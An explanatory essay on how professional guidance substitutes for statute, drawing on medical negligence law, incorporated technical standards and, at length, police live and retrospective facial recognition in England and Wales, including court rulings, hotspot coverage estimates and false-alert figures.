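# Professional guidance in place of statute: its record in policing, medicine and engineering, and what it means for AI

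## How guidance without statutory force can bind people

Professional guidance is a written standard of conduct that a professional body, employer, regulator or industry group issues and that is not itself law. A statute is a law that a legislature passes, with duties or powers that courts and regulators can enforce directly. Guidance is a form of what lawyers call soft law, which sets expectations that governments do not directly enforce and also includes voluntary technical standards and company pledges. Much of what limits artificial intelligence (AI) in police forces, hospitals and companies is soft law. The arrangement is older than AI. Engineers, doctors and biologists wrote the rules for steam boilers, fertility treatment and gene research, and legislatures gave some of these rules legal force later and others none.

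Guidance binds people through something outside the document, usually a backstop, meaning a body or law that can penalize anyone who ignores it. In most cases, the type of backstop and whether anyone uses it matter more than the guidance's wording.

### From pledge to statute

A company pledge is one of the weakest forms of such guidance. In June 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced seven principles for the company's AI work. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gary Marchant (2019) counts them among the early attempts to govern AI without legislation. Google wrote the principles and could change them without anyone's permission, and no official had direct power to enforce them.

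Professional guidance comes from a body with some authority over its readers. The General Medical Council, which keeps the United Kingdom's medical register, publishes *Good medical practice* as its core guidance for doctors. The council says the guidance "isn't a set of rules" and expects doctors to use their judgement in applying it. It reserves "you must" for legal or ethical duties that doctors have to meet or justify not meeting, and uses "you should" where a duty may not apply or where something outside the doctor's control may make it hard to comply.

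A statutory code of practice is a code issued under a power in a statute, and certain bodies must follow it or take it into account. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, British ministers issue codes on how officers in England and Wales detain and question suspects. Breaking one of these codes is not in itself an offence, but a court must take the code into account where it is relevant, and the judge may exclude a confession as a result.

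California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, which Marco Pasqua mentions in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, is a statute, and the state can take a developer to court for breaking it.

A rule's legal status is a poor guide to how much force it has in practice. A doctor who flouts the medical council's guidance badly enough can lose the right to practise, while someone who breaks an unenforced statute may face no penalty.

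### How a non-binding document gains force

Professional discipline is the most direct route. When someone raises a concern about a doctor, the General Medical Council asks whether the doctor poses a current and ongoing risk to patients, to public confidence in the profession or to its standards. It considers how far the doctor departed from the guidance, whether the behaviour was persistent, what was going on in the workplace and how the doctor responded. It does not treat every departure as serious. Licensed doctors also have annual appraisals, so the guidance affects even those nobody has complained about. Both mechanisms depend on licensing, and most people who build AI systems do not hold a licence.

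Even in a licensed profession with active regulators, publishing guidance can do little by itself. In June 2025 the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) dealt with two cases of lawyers who had used, or appeared to have used, generative AI to prepare court documents containing false material. The judges acted under the court's inherent power to enforce the duties that lawyers owe to it. Regulators had already issued guidance on AI, but the court held that this "on its own is insufficient", as Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* (2025) reports. It told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to put practical and effective measures in place, and warned that future cases would examine whether they had. Two cases can't show how common the misuse was, but in these the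 judges treated the guidance as a starting point and added their own threat to it.

Negligence law reaches people whom no professional body disciplines, because anyone who suffers harm can sue. The general English test compares the defendant with a reasonably competent person doing the same thing. For doctors, the courts rely largely on the profession's own standards. Under the test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), as the UK Supreme Court restated it in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a doctor is not negligent in diagnosis or treatment if they followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. However, the House of Lords held in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, reported in 1998, that in a rare case a court may reject that opinion if it cannot withstand logical analysis.

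*McCulloch* shows how this applies to a written guideline. A 39-year-old man died in 2012 after a cardiologist chose not to offer him anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen for suspected inflammation around the heart. Leading textbooks advocated the drugs for that condition and European cardiology guidelines supported their use. But he was not in pain when the cardiologist saw him, the diagnosis was uncertain, and the expert witnesses disagreed about whether such a patient needed the drugs. The family lost because a responsible body of doctors would have done as the cardiologist did. A guideline is therefore strong evidence of responsible practice, but it does not settle the case. A doctor who follows it has a ready defence, while one who departs from it needs respectable colleagues who would have done the same.

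The courts do not always defer to the profession. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), they have decided for themselves which risks of a treatment a doctor must disclose, because patients have the right to decide which risks they will run. Marchant argues that in American law, a company's failure to meet a voluntary standard from a well-known engineering body could count as evidence that it did not take reasonable care.

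Insurers, funders and journals can also enforce guidance without a court. Marchant points out that insurers can make a risk-management programme a condition of cover, as some did for nanotechnology, and that funders can attach a code of conduct to a grant. Scientists who want to publish stem cell research in a top journal must show that they kept to agreed standards, an example Marchant gives in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). This works because researchers need the journals, so it would not affect a company that pays for its own research and publishes nothing.

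Contracts can make guidance binding, but usually only between the parties. A hospital buying diagnostic software can write a technical standard into the purchase contract, and the supplier then owes the hospital compliance under ordinary contract law. A patient harmed by the software will usually have no claim under that contract. Employment contracts can bind people within an organisation in a similar way. A police force can discipline officers who ignore its policy, whatever the policy's legal status.

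Even a company pledge may have some legal backing. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and Marchant suggests that it could pursue a company that publicly commits to a code and then breaks it. Because the penalty would be for breaking a promise, a company that makes few or vague promises has less to fear than one that promises a lot.

The last route, incorporation by reference, turns guidance into law. A regulator names a privately written standard in a rule, and the standard becomes binding even though the rule doesn't reproduce its text. The D.C. Circuit's *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023) gives the example of portable fire extinguishers. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes a standard for them that includes monthly inspection. A federal regulation requires shipyard operators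 to select, maintain and test their extinguishers according to that standard, so the law requires them to carry out the monthly inspection. US federal regulations contain more than 27,000 such incorporations. Congress has encouraged them because they spare agencies duplicated effort and keep legal standards close to industry practice.

Standards bodies hold copyright in their texts and sell them, even when the texts have been incorporated into law. Three of these bodies sued a non-profit group for putting incorporated standards online, and the D.C. Circuit ruled that non-commercial posting of this kind is fair use. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), another federal appeals court let a for-profit company keep such standards online while its case continued. The court found no error in the lower court's view that the company's fair use defence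 was likely to succeed.

The 2023 case also exposed a problem for anyone who values guidance because it is easy to revise. The parties had examined 217 incorporated standards, all of which were out of date as industry recommendations, yet most were still law. These standards were in a lawsuit and may not be typical of the 27,000, but the same mechanism applies generally. A private body can update its text at any time, but the legal duty stays with the old edition until the regulator acts.

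### The pacing problem

The main argument for guidance over statute is speed. AI changes faster than legislatures and agencies can write rules, a mismatch that scholars of technology law call the pacing problem. Marchant adds that AI cuts across industries and agency jurisdictions, that no existing regulator covers some of the worries about it, such as mass unemployment, and that governments hesitate to burden their own firms in an international race. A professional body can write guidance relatively quickly, try several versions at once, address any concern and apply the result across borders. Marchant calls soft law a "second best solution" that is often the only one available at first. Some experts had insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, for example, but fifteen years later the United States still had no statute specific to it.

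Adam Thierer, a policy analyst and firm critic of preemptive technology regulation, argued on the Technology Liberation Front blog in 2022 that Congress had nearly stopped acting on technology, so even people who want strict rules need a backup plan. For example, members of both parties agreed that the country needed a federal law on driverless cars, but year after year they failed to pass one. Thierer also thinks guidance is better on the merits, because preemptive rules block useful experiments, while product recalls, consumer protection agencies and lawsuits can deal with harms once they appear.

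Expertise is the other half of the case, and courts rely on it more than either writer does. The UK Supreme Court left it to doctors to judge which treatments are reasonable alternatives, partly because this was consistent with medical expertise and guidance. It also wanted to avoid making doctors describe treatments that they and their peers consider inappropriate.

The pacing argument is right about a good deal, but it confuses the speed of technology with political obstacles to legislation. Thierer himself attributes the failure of the car bills partly to opposition from unions and trial lawyers and to a Congress with little attention to spare. These obstacles would delay a law even if the technology were not changing. Legislation did pass where the political will existed. The European Union's expert group published its ethics guidelines for AI in 2019, and the EU's AI Act followed in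 2024, with requirements that Pasqua traces back to those guidelines. Five years is slow by the standards of AI, but the sequence also fits Marchant's expectation that guidance often serves as a trial run before becoming law.

### The objections

Guidance works when the people it addresses have a reason to follow it. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez (2021), in *Transitioning From Ideas to Action*, calls this reliance on aligned incentives soft law's "most cited weakness". Marchant concedes that only responsible firms comply, that the language is often too vague to measure compliance, and that some organisations adopt a code mainly to look as if they are dealing with a problem. Of the 634 AI programmes that Gutierrez and Marchant collected, about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring compliance.

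How much this matters depends on what the guidance asks for. Firms follow a standard that makes their products work together because each firm benefits. Marchant regards AI as a harder case because some of the guidance, such as a rule against manipulating users, would cost companies money.

Fear of legislation can supply the missing incentive. *Soft law 2.0*, a summary of the Arizona State University research, gives the example of video game publishers, who set up their own age-rating system to keep the government out of their business. This creates a problem for Thierer's argument that guidance must fill the gap because Congress is paralysed. If companies behave well to head off a statute, they lose that incentive when everyone knows Congress cannot pass one, and the guidance will be weak, at least where no other backstop exists. Thierer would presumably reply that existing agencies and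 courts are backstop enough. That is plausible for a faulty product but much less so for a harm that no existing law covers. Pasqua makes the related point that guidelines cannot define crimes or give victims a remedy.

The remaining objection is that nobody elected the people who write the guidance. A bill passes through several stages in each House of the British Parliament, and members can amend it. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee complained in *Democracy Denied?* (2021) that power had shifted from Parliament to ministers. According to UK Parliament's notice on the report, part of the complaint was that ministers sometimes make rules with legislative effect under names such as "protocols" or "guidance", often without parliamentary oversight.

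The committee had government departments in mind. Its objection is stronger for a medical college or an engineering society in that Parliament has no minister to question, but weaker in that such a body cannot compel the general public unless a court, regulator or employer takes up its text. Courts provide a partial check because they can ask whether a non-statutory rule is clear and public enough to justify interfering with someone's rights, as they have with police use of facial recognition.

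### Four measures

Judging whether guidance worked takes four separate measurements, because guidance can succeed on one and fail on another. Suppose, for example, that a professional body asks hospitals to have a clinician check every AI-drafted letter before it goes to a patient.

- Adoption is the share of organisations that take up a technology or a piece of guidance, and how fast they do it. Here it is the share of hospitals that make the check their policy.
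- The compliance rate is the share of the relevant decisions or organisations in which people followed the guidance. Here it is the share of letters that a clinician really checked.
- The outcome is the change in the harm or benefit that the guidance was meant to affect: whether fewer patients receive a letter with a dangerous error in it. Clinicians could check every letter, skim them all and miss the errors, so full compliance is compatible with no improvement.
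- Legitimacy is whether the people affected, the courts and elected bodies accept that the rule-maker had the right to set the rules. Patients might object that no one asked them about AI letters in the first place, however few errors got through.

Compliance rates need particular care because they are usually published as averages. In an invented example, all 43 hospitals adopt the rule. Forty are small, send 100 letters each and check 98% of them. Three are large, send 1,000 each and check 50%.

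| Hospitals | Letters sent | Checked | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 small | 4,000 | 3,920 | 80 |
| 3 large | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| All 43 | 7,000 | 5,420 | 1,580 |

The average of the hospitals' own rates is (40 × 98 + 3 × 50) ÷ 43, or 94.7%, while the rate across all letters is 5,420 ÷ 7,000, or 77.4%. Both calculations are correct, but the second is closer to what a patient would want to know because it gives equal weight to each letter rather than each hospital. The three large hospitals account for 1,500 of the 1,580 breaches, about 95%.

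The choice of average also affects where a regulator would send its inspectors. If the forty small hospitals went from 98% to perfect compliance, the average across hospitals would rise to 96.5%, and 80 fewer letters would go out unchecked. If the three large ones went from 50% to 75%, that average would rise to 96.4%, but 750 fewer letters would go out unchecked.

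## Live facial recognition by police in England and Wales

Live facial recognition (LFR) is software that compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of people the police want to find. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has used it since 2016, but Parliament has never passed an Act specifically about it. Officers work under general statutes on data protection, human rights and equality, a statutory code of practice on surveillance cameras, national guidance from the police's professional body, and their own force's policy, which contains most of the detail. The courts have twice considered whether these rules are a sufficient legal basis for scanning millions of people. The police lost the first case but won the second, which concerned a better policy. The government still decided in November 2026 to legislate.

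### How a deployment works

The High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe how the Met uses live facial recognition (LFR) in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. Before a deployment, officers compile a watchlist from existing photographs of the people they are looking for. The software turns each face into a set of numbers called a biometric template. Officers then set up cameras, usually movable ones, in a public place, with signs telling people that LFR is in use. When someone walks through the area where the cameras can capture a reliable image, the software makes a template of their face and compares it with every template on the watchlist.

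Each comparison produces a similarity score. If a score exceeds a threshold that the force set beforehand, the system alerts officers to a possible match. Otherwise, it immediately deletes the passer-by's template and blurs the face in the footage that officers see. The Met normally deletes the watchlist within 24 hours and the footage within 31 days.

After an alert, a specially trained officer compares the two images and decides whether the match is good enough to act on. The Met expects officers to speak to the person in most cases. But an alert alone is not enough to arrest, search or detain anyone, and officers should make further enquiries first.

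A lower threshold wrongly flags more people but misses fewer of those on the watchlist. A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because the software compares each face with every name. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Met's system on footage from real deployments. At a threshold of 0.6 it found one false alert for every 6,000 faces when the watchlist had 10,000 names, and one for every 60,000 when it had 1,000. The Met's watchlists averaged about 15,500 names in the eight months from September 2024. The force had raised its threshold to 0.62 and then 0.64 in July 2024, which lowers the rate of false alerts.

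### What counts as law

The police do not need a statute to use live facial recognition. The courts trace the power to officers' common law duty to prevent and detect crime, which lets them take and use photographs. The police do need a statute for physically intrusive methods, such as taking fingerprints or DNA or entering a home. Both cases were therefore about the limits on the common law power.

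Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A public authority may interfere with it only "in accordance with the law", and only where necessary for a purpose such as preventing crime. The courts first decide whether the interference is in accordance with the law, then whether it is necessary.

"Law" here is wider than statute. It can include rules in a police policy, provided they operate within a legal framework and can be effectively enforced. The public must be able to find the rules, understand them and foresee roughly how they will apply. The rules must not give officers a discretion so broad that its scope is, in the words of the Supreme Court judge Lord Sumption, "in practice dependent on the will of those who apply it". The more intrusive the power, the more precise the rules must be. Professional guidance can therefore take the place of a statute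 where the state interferes with privacy, but only if it is specific enough to limit officers' discretion.

South Wales Police failed that test. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of LFR in Cardiff and lost in the Divisional Court in 2019, but the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in August 2020 in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. The Court of Appeal placed LFR somewhere between keeping photographs on a database and keeping fingerprints or DNA. The technology automatically processes sensitive data about large numbers of people, nearly all of whom are of no interest to the police.

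The court found two gaps, which lawyers call the "who" and "where" questions. The force's documents let officers list people suspected of an offence, wanted on a warrant or vulnerable, and the court thought those categories clear enough. But they also let officers list "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. None of the documents set criteria for where the cameras could go.

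The statutory code on surveillance cameras legally outranks a force's own policy, but it had no criteria for watchlists and did not tell forces what their rules on location should contain. The detail that would have satisfied the court therefore had to come from the force's own documents.

Bridges lost his argument on necessity. Officers had not stopped him, and the court held that the effect on him was negligible and did not count for more because many other people were affected in the same way. But it found that the force had breached its equality duty by not doing enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

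The Court of Appeal accepted that local rules could be enough, without a statute or national policy, and declined to write those rules itself. South Wales Police could fix the fault by rewriting its own documents, and each of the 43 territorial forces could decide for itself who could be put on a watchlist and where the technology could be used.

### The national guidance

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, published national guidance on LFR in March 2022 as part of its Authorised Professional Practice (APP). The College wants each force that uses LFR to publish its own policy, with criteria for watchlists and locations. It also wants forces to assess the effects on privacy and equality before deployments, and to have a senior officer authorise deployments in writing. The APP is largely a set of instructions for writing a local policy, which is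 what the Court of Appeal had found inadequate.

The College expects forces to have regard to the APP, but they may depart from it for good reason. Departing from it is not in itself an offence. A force's own published policy has more legal force than the national guidance, because English public law generally holds a public body to its own policy unless it has good reason to depart from it. A person stopped in the street can therefore rely more on the local policy than on the national guidance.

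### The Met's rewritten policy

On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge, the Met's cameras matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a photograph of his brother. The brother was on the watchlist because he was accused of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson. Officers doubted that they had the right man but questioned Thompson anyway, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He eventually satisfied them by showing a photograph of his passport on his phone.

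Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, issued a claim against the Met in May 2024. In June the Met asked them to pause the claim while it reviewed its policy, accepting that parts of the policy were unclear and could make it look more permissive than the Met intended. The new policy took effect on 11 September 2024. The Met paid Thompson a settlement over the stop, and the claimants changed their case to challenge the new policy.

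Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* presents the new policy as a result of the legal action. It points out that the Met removed broad categories that had let officers list victims, people "at risk of harm" and associates of people already on a watchlist. The dates only partly support the link to the legal action, since the Met had decided on the review in March, two months before the claim, but the lawsuit may still have affected what the review produced. Officers can still list vulnerable people and victims of serious crime, but only with specific intelligence that the person is likely to be at the location.

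Under the new policy, officers can use LFR for three purposes: to police hotspots, to protect major events and critical infrastructure, or to find someone whom specific intelligence places at a location. They must follow the rules on watchlists, images and locations, tell the public, and get written approval from an authorising officer. That officer must refuse if the deployment would be disproportionate, for example because a less intrusive method would do.

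At a crime hotspot, officers can list people they reasonably suspect of the types of offence common there, and people under court orders linked to those offences. The types range from terrorism to theft and immigration offences. Officers can also list anyone they suspect of a serious crime, anyone wanted by the courts, and offenders under the public protection arrangements that cover many sexual and violent criminals. The Met's barrister accepted that people in these last three groups need no connection with the location.

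The claimants argued that this left the police free to put cameras in almost any crowded place. Holgate and Farbey disagreed in April 2026 and dismissed the claim. In their view, the rules on purpose, people and place interlocked, and the duty to refuse disproportionate deployments applied to all of them. The claimants objected in particular to officers identifying hotspots from "operational experience". The judges read the phrase to mean the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge of London, not an individual officer's hunch. They also noted that the claimants' barrister, who had proposed specific safeguards in *Bridges*, named none that this policy lacked.

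The judgment is convincing on the main point. The Met's policy has criteria where South Wales Police had none, and a senior officer has to apply them in writing. But the judges also held that adding people with no link to the area made the watchlist no more intrusive for innocent passers-by. This is doubtful, because the laboratory results they had summarised earlier indicate that a longer list produces more false matches, and so more people in Thompson's position. The extra harm may be small, as false alerts have become rare.

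### How much of London is a hotspot

The Met's rule on crime hotspots shows that a clear policy can still leave police a lot of discretion. The Met divides the roughly 1,570 square kilometres of London that it polices into a fixed grid of about 15,000 hexagons, each with sides of 200 metres and an area of about 0.104 square kilometres. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate "and/or" the rate at which its crime is rising is in the top quarter for the local command area.

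Either test alone admits 25% of the hexagons. If a hexagon can qualify under either test, the share that qualifies is 50% minus the share that passes both. That gives 25% if the same hexagons pass both tests, 50% if no hexagon passes both, and 43.75% if the tests are statistically independent, because 6.25% (a quarter of a quarter) would then pass both.

The overlap could well be small. If the Met measures a rise in percentage terms, crime doubles in a quiet hexagon that goes from two burglaries to four, while a busy one would need many more additional offences to match that rise. Every command area also always has a top quarter, so the number of hotspots would stay about the same if crime halved everywhere.

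Lindsey Chiswick, the Met director responsible for LFR, told the court that hotspots cover 25% of London. She explained that the Met scores each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they did and the number of days on which they happened, then adjusts for neighbouring hexagons. These factors measure the level of crime but not whether it is rising, so 25% is what a ranking on level alone would give. The policy's wording would let the Met treat more than 25% of London as hotspots.

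The claimants instructed Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, to estimate the same share from public data. His first figure for hotspots, 47%, is close to the share expected under independence.

| Estimate | What it covers | In a hotspot | With access routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utley, second report | All land, in square cells | 47% | 85% |
| Utley, third report | Roads, tracks, paths and roadsides | 52% | 62% |
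| The Met | All land, in hexagons | 25% | Not given |
| The Met | Parts of hotspots where LFR could be deployed | 7.6% | Not given |

Access routes explain the jump to 85%, because the police may also place cameras on routes into a hotspot within about 300 metres of it. A single hexagon and a 300-metre margin around it together cover about seven times the hexagon's area. Chiswick objected that only real access routes count, and that Utley had included back gardens, private buildings and the Thames. Utley then redid the work for streets alone, which brought the total down to 62%. The 52% in that report seems to be a share of street space, and it can exceed the 50% ceiling because hotspots probably have more streets than the rest of London.

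The Met's 7.6% and Utley's 62% seem to be shares of different things. The Met's figure is the usable parts of hotspots, mostly roads and footpaths, as a share of all the land in London. Those parts make up about 30% of the hotspot land (7.6 ÷ 25). If public space takes up a similar proportion of the land elsewhere, then about a quarter of London's usable public space is inside a hotspot even on the Met's figures, before adding any access routes. A share of the streets is a better measure of how likely someone is to walk through an eligible area, because it leaves out land the public doesn't walk through, such as back gardens.

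The judges refused to admit Utley's reports. They held that the area a policy covers has no inherent link to its lawfulness, since a broad rule can be clear and a narrow one arbitrary. They noted that the claimants had not challenged the choice of the top quarter over, say, the top tenth. Utley also had not studied footfall, although the claimants' argument was about crowded places. In Chiswick's examples, cameras at two hotspots recorded very different numbers of faces, about 97 a minute at the Westfield shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush and about 9 a minute at Thornton Heath. Tower Bridge and Knightsbridge are busy but would not qualify as hotspots.

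The judges were right about arbitrariness, because a rule can cover a wide area and still limit officers' discretion. A rule allowing cameras anywhere in London only on Tuesdays would do both. But the test also requires that people can foresee how the rules will affect them, and a rule covering somewhere between a quarter and nearly two-thirds of the streets doesn't help Londoners much to do so. Advance notice on the Met's website probably helps more.

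The hotspot rule also leaves the choice of location largely to the Met. About 3,800 hexagons, a quarter of the 15,000, qualify as hotspots, and the force carried out 130 deployments of all kinds in the eight months after the policy began. A group chaired by a deputy assistant commissioner considers bids for the equipment, so senior officers choose under a procedure, which is the kind of discretion the court was willing to accept.

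### What the court did not decide

The claimants did not argue that LFR was unnecessary or disproportionate, as their barrister confirmed. The judges stressed that they were not ruling on the merits of the technology, and decided only that the policy was clear enough to count as law. William Page, a Birmingham law lecturer, argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (2026) that the ruling leaves the legality of LFR resting on an incomplete analysis, even though supporters of LFR cite the ruling as a reason for wider use.

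A challenge on proportionality would have had some evidence to support it. According to the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened in the case, the Met scanned about 1.7 million faces in the 130 deployments, an average of about 13,000 each. Positive identifications averaged 0.06% of the watchlist, or about nine people per deployment, and at least one deployment found nobody. Whether nine identifications justify scanning 13,000 people depends on who the nine are and whether officers could have found them in another way. The obstacle to such a challenge is *Bridges*, where the Court of Appeal gave almost no weight to a scan that leads to nothing, however many people are scanned. Someone whom officers wrongly stopped and questioned, as they did Thompson, would have a stronger claim.

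Race also got little attention. The claimants suggested that the policy could lead police to deploy cameras disproportionately in areas where ethnic minorities live, but they brought no claim under the equality duty, and the judges called the point "no more than faintly asserted". The judges accepted that a discriminatory policy could fail the legal test. Under the policy, authorising officers are to consider whether a deployment will affect one group in particular. Page doubts that this would prevent discriminatory choices of location.

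*Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case*, by Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, argues that the judgment leaves several questions that should be properly argued in court, including one about the software. The National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference between races or sexes at a threshold of 0.6, and nobody disputed that in court. The paper responds that a difference can be unfair in practice without being statistically significant, and that lowering the threshold did introduce racial bias in the tests. The threshold therefore matters for equality as well as accuracy, and a force using a lower one cannot rely on the Met's result.

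The judges also declined to consider the fixed cameras that the Met had recently installed in part of Croydon, in south London, calling their possible consequences speculation. The Met's policy mainly addresses temporary deployments, and Page thinks the force will have to amend it as fixed cameras spread.

Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* quotes Carlo as saying that she and Thompson planned to appeal. A month later, Page still described Thompson as intending to appeal, and Big Brother Watch has been raising money for the case. Unless the Court of Appeal hears it and disagrees, the April ruling remains the main authority on what makes an LFR policy lawful.

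### Adoption and results

Use of LFR is growing quickly in the forces that have it. The Commission's figure of 1.7 million faces in eight months averages about 213,000 a month. Big Brother Watch puts the London total for 2025 at 4.2 million, or 350,000 a month. The government has put £11 million into tripling the number of LFR vans available to forces in England and Wales. Across policing, however, forces have taken up new technology unevenly. The Home Affairs Committee of MPs opened an inquiry on 25 November, and its *New inquiry* (2026) cites the government's own complaint about "patchy adoption across forces".

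False alerts in London have become rarer. From January to 10 September 2024 there was one for every 33,435 faces scanned, and 2.1% of all alerts were false. From then until the end of the year the Met recorded 453 alerts and no false ones. At the earlier rate there would have been nine or ten. The drop is more likely due to the Met raising the threshold to 0.64 about seven weeks before that period than to the new policy, which came in at its start. Between 1 January and 10 October 2025 there were 12 false alerts, and in four of them officers did not approach the person. If the Met scanned faces at an even pace that year, this is about one for every 270,000 faces.

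These figures count only people the system wrongly matched, not watchlisted people it missed or correct matches that did not lead to an arrest. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 for breaching their conditions. The other 79 were correct matches, but the police had no breach to arrest them for. Whether those stops were worthwhile depends on what one thinks checks on registered offenders are for, not on the false alert rate.

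The best publicised results come from Croydon, where fixed cameras led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, or about one a day, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Those arrested included people wanted for rape and kidnap. The Met also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. The fall in crime may not be a direct result of the cameras, because the announcement gives no figure for similar places without them. Crime could have been falling in Croydon anyway, or offenders could have moved a few streets away.

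Police compliance is harder to establish. The clearest sign of a problem emerged in the High Court. Each watchlist should fit its deployment, but the Met's records for 2023 and 2024 showed two lists of exactly the same size at different locations. Because the lists had 10,000 to 17,000 names, the judges thought coincidence unlikely and accepted that the Met may have used the same list twice. They drew no conclusion from this because the case was about the text of the policy. Some of those deployments also predate the new policy.

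Outsiders will struggle to settle such questions later because the Met deletes its watchlists within a day. Oswald and colleagues point out that nobody can then independently assess how officers compiled a list or whom the cameras missed. Deletion protects the people on the list but also removes the best evidence of whether the force followed its own policy. A regulator could avoid this problem by inspecting lists before they are deleted. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, began auditing police use of facial recognition in 2025, giving the public at least one check that does not depend on a lawsuit.

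Enforcement has so far come mostly through lawsuits, which are a weak safeguard. *Bridges* took about two years to reach a result, and *Thompson and Carlo*, which depended on donations from hundreds of people, took nearly as long. Judges in such cases decide whether the policy is lawful and rarely consider whether officers on a particular street followed it.

### Public acceptance and the planned statute

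The courts have accepted that the police may write these rules, but the public's view is more conditional. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) draws on a consultation that ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and an earlier survey of a representative sample of 3,920 adults in England and Wales. The survey covered people's knowledge of the technology, the uses they found acceptable and their concerns. It is the better guide to general opinion, since people who choose to answer a consultation often feel strongly about the subject. The Home Office concluded that the public supports a specific law but disagrees on what it should contain. It also reported strong support for police use of the technology and a wish for stronger safeguards on how widely the police use it.

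Those two findings are compatible, because someone can want the police to catch a rapist with a camera and still object to the police deciding for themselves where the cameras go. A smaller group objects to the scanning itself. Carlo told the court that she had stayed away from a republican demonstration at the King's Coronation because the Met had announced that it would use LFR there. The Equality and Human Rights Commission accepts that LFR can help to tackle crime, but wants the police to meet a higher standard of justification before using it at protests.

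On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate. An independent watchdog would advise on standards and monitor forces, and in extreme cases could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Ministers would consult the watchdog and write a statutory code of practice that all forces must follow, with a separate code for shops and other businesses. Police would have to use software that had passed independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. The same framework would cover retrospective facial recognition, in which officers compare a stored image with a database of known faces. Tests have found racial bias in the software that the Police National Database uses for these searches.

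The Home Office now wants police to use LFR only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present" in an area, which goes beyond what the courts have required. In *Bridges*, the claimant's lawyers argued for a similar but much stricter test, under which police would need a reasonable suspicion, or see a real probability, that someone on the watchlist would be there. Neither court thought this necessary. With 15,000 names on a list, somebody on it could be present in almost any busy part of London, so the Home Office's rule would change little unless the code tightened it.

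The watchdog is the bigger change. A body that can inspect deployments, compare forces and go to court would examine whether officers follow the policy, a question neither judgment reached. It would also spare people like Thompson from having to raise money for a case. Its effect will depend largely on whether it gets the staff and access it needs.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of these technologies in England and Wales and supports the plan. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), dated 17 November, he reported that recent deployments he had observed "show differences in practice between police forces". *Bridges* had left forces to write their own rules six years earlier, and the College had tried to standardise them four years earlier. The differences are fairly predictable, because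 each force answers "who" and "where" for itself and the APP does not require them all to answer in the same way.

Webster also said the government had not yet explained which safeguards would go into the Act and which into the code, how the law would define necessity and proportionality, or whether the watchdog would have enough money. The division between Act and code matters most for how long the safeguards last, because ministers can usually revise a code more easily than Parliament can amend an Act. The government intends to legislate through its Police Reform Bill. When Webster made his statement, ministers had not yet introduced the bill in Parliament, and forces were still working under the APP and their own policies.

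## Police searches of stored face images in the United States and Britain

Police search stored photographs far more widely than they use live cameras, though live cameras get most of the publicity. All 43 forces in England and Wales search stored photographs, but only 13 were using live cameras in March 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. Most police policies on these searches, known as retrospective facial recognition, treat a match as a lead and require officers to have other evidence before they arrest anyone. This rule is hard to enforce because outsiders rarely learn how much weight an officer gave to the match.

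### How a search works

An officer submits a probe image, which is a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software scores its similarity to every image in the database and returns the closest faces in order, as a candidate list. Police set the length of the list and the minimum score for getting on it. A trained operator then compares the faces by eye and passes any likely match to an investigating officer. British forces use the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million police photographs of people in custody. They run about 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software.

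If police set no threshold, the software always returns a list. When the wanted person isn't in the database, everyone on that list is the wrong person. A threshold removes many of these false candidates but, as with live cameras, it also removes some of the right people. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured this trade-off for the software that the Police National Database uses. Testers ran 3,513 searches for people in a test database of about 180,000 images, and 3,914 for people not in it.

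| Threshold | Searches that missed the right person, when present | Searches that returned a wrong person, when the right one was absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Police searches probably do worse, because the test photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, while security footage often isn't. The national database is also about 100 times larger than the test database, so it is more likely to contain a stranger who resembles the suspect.

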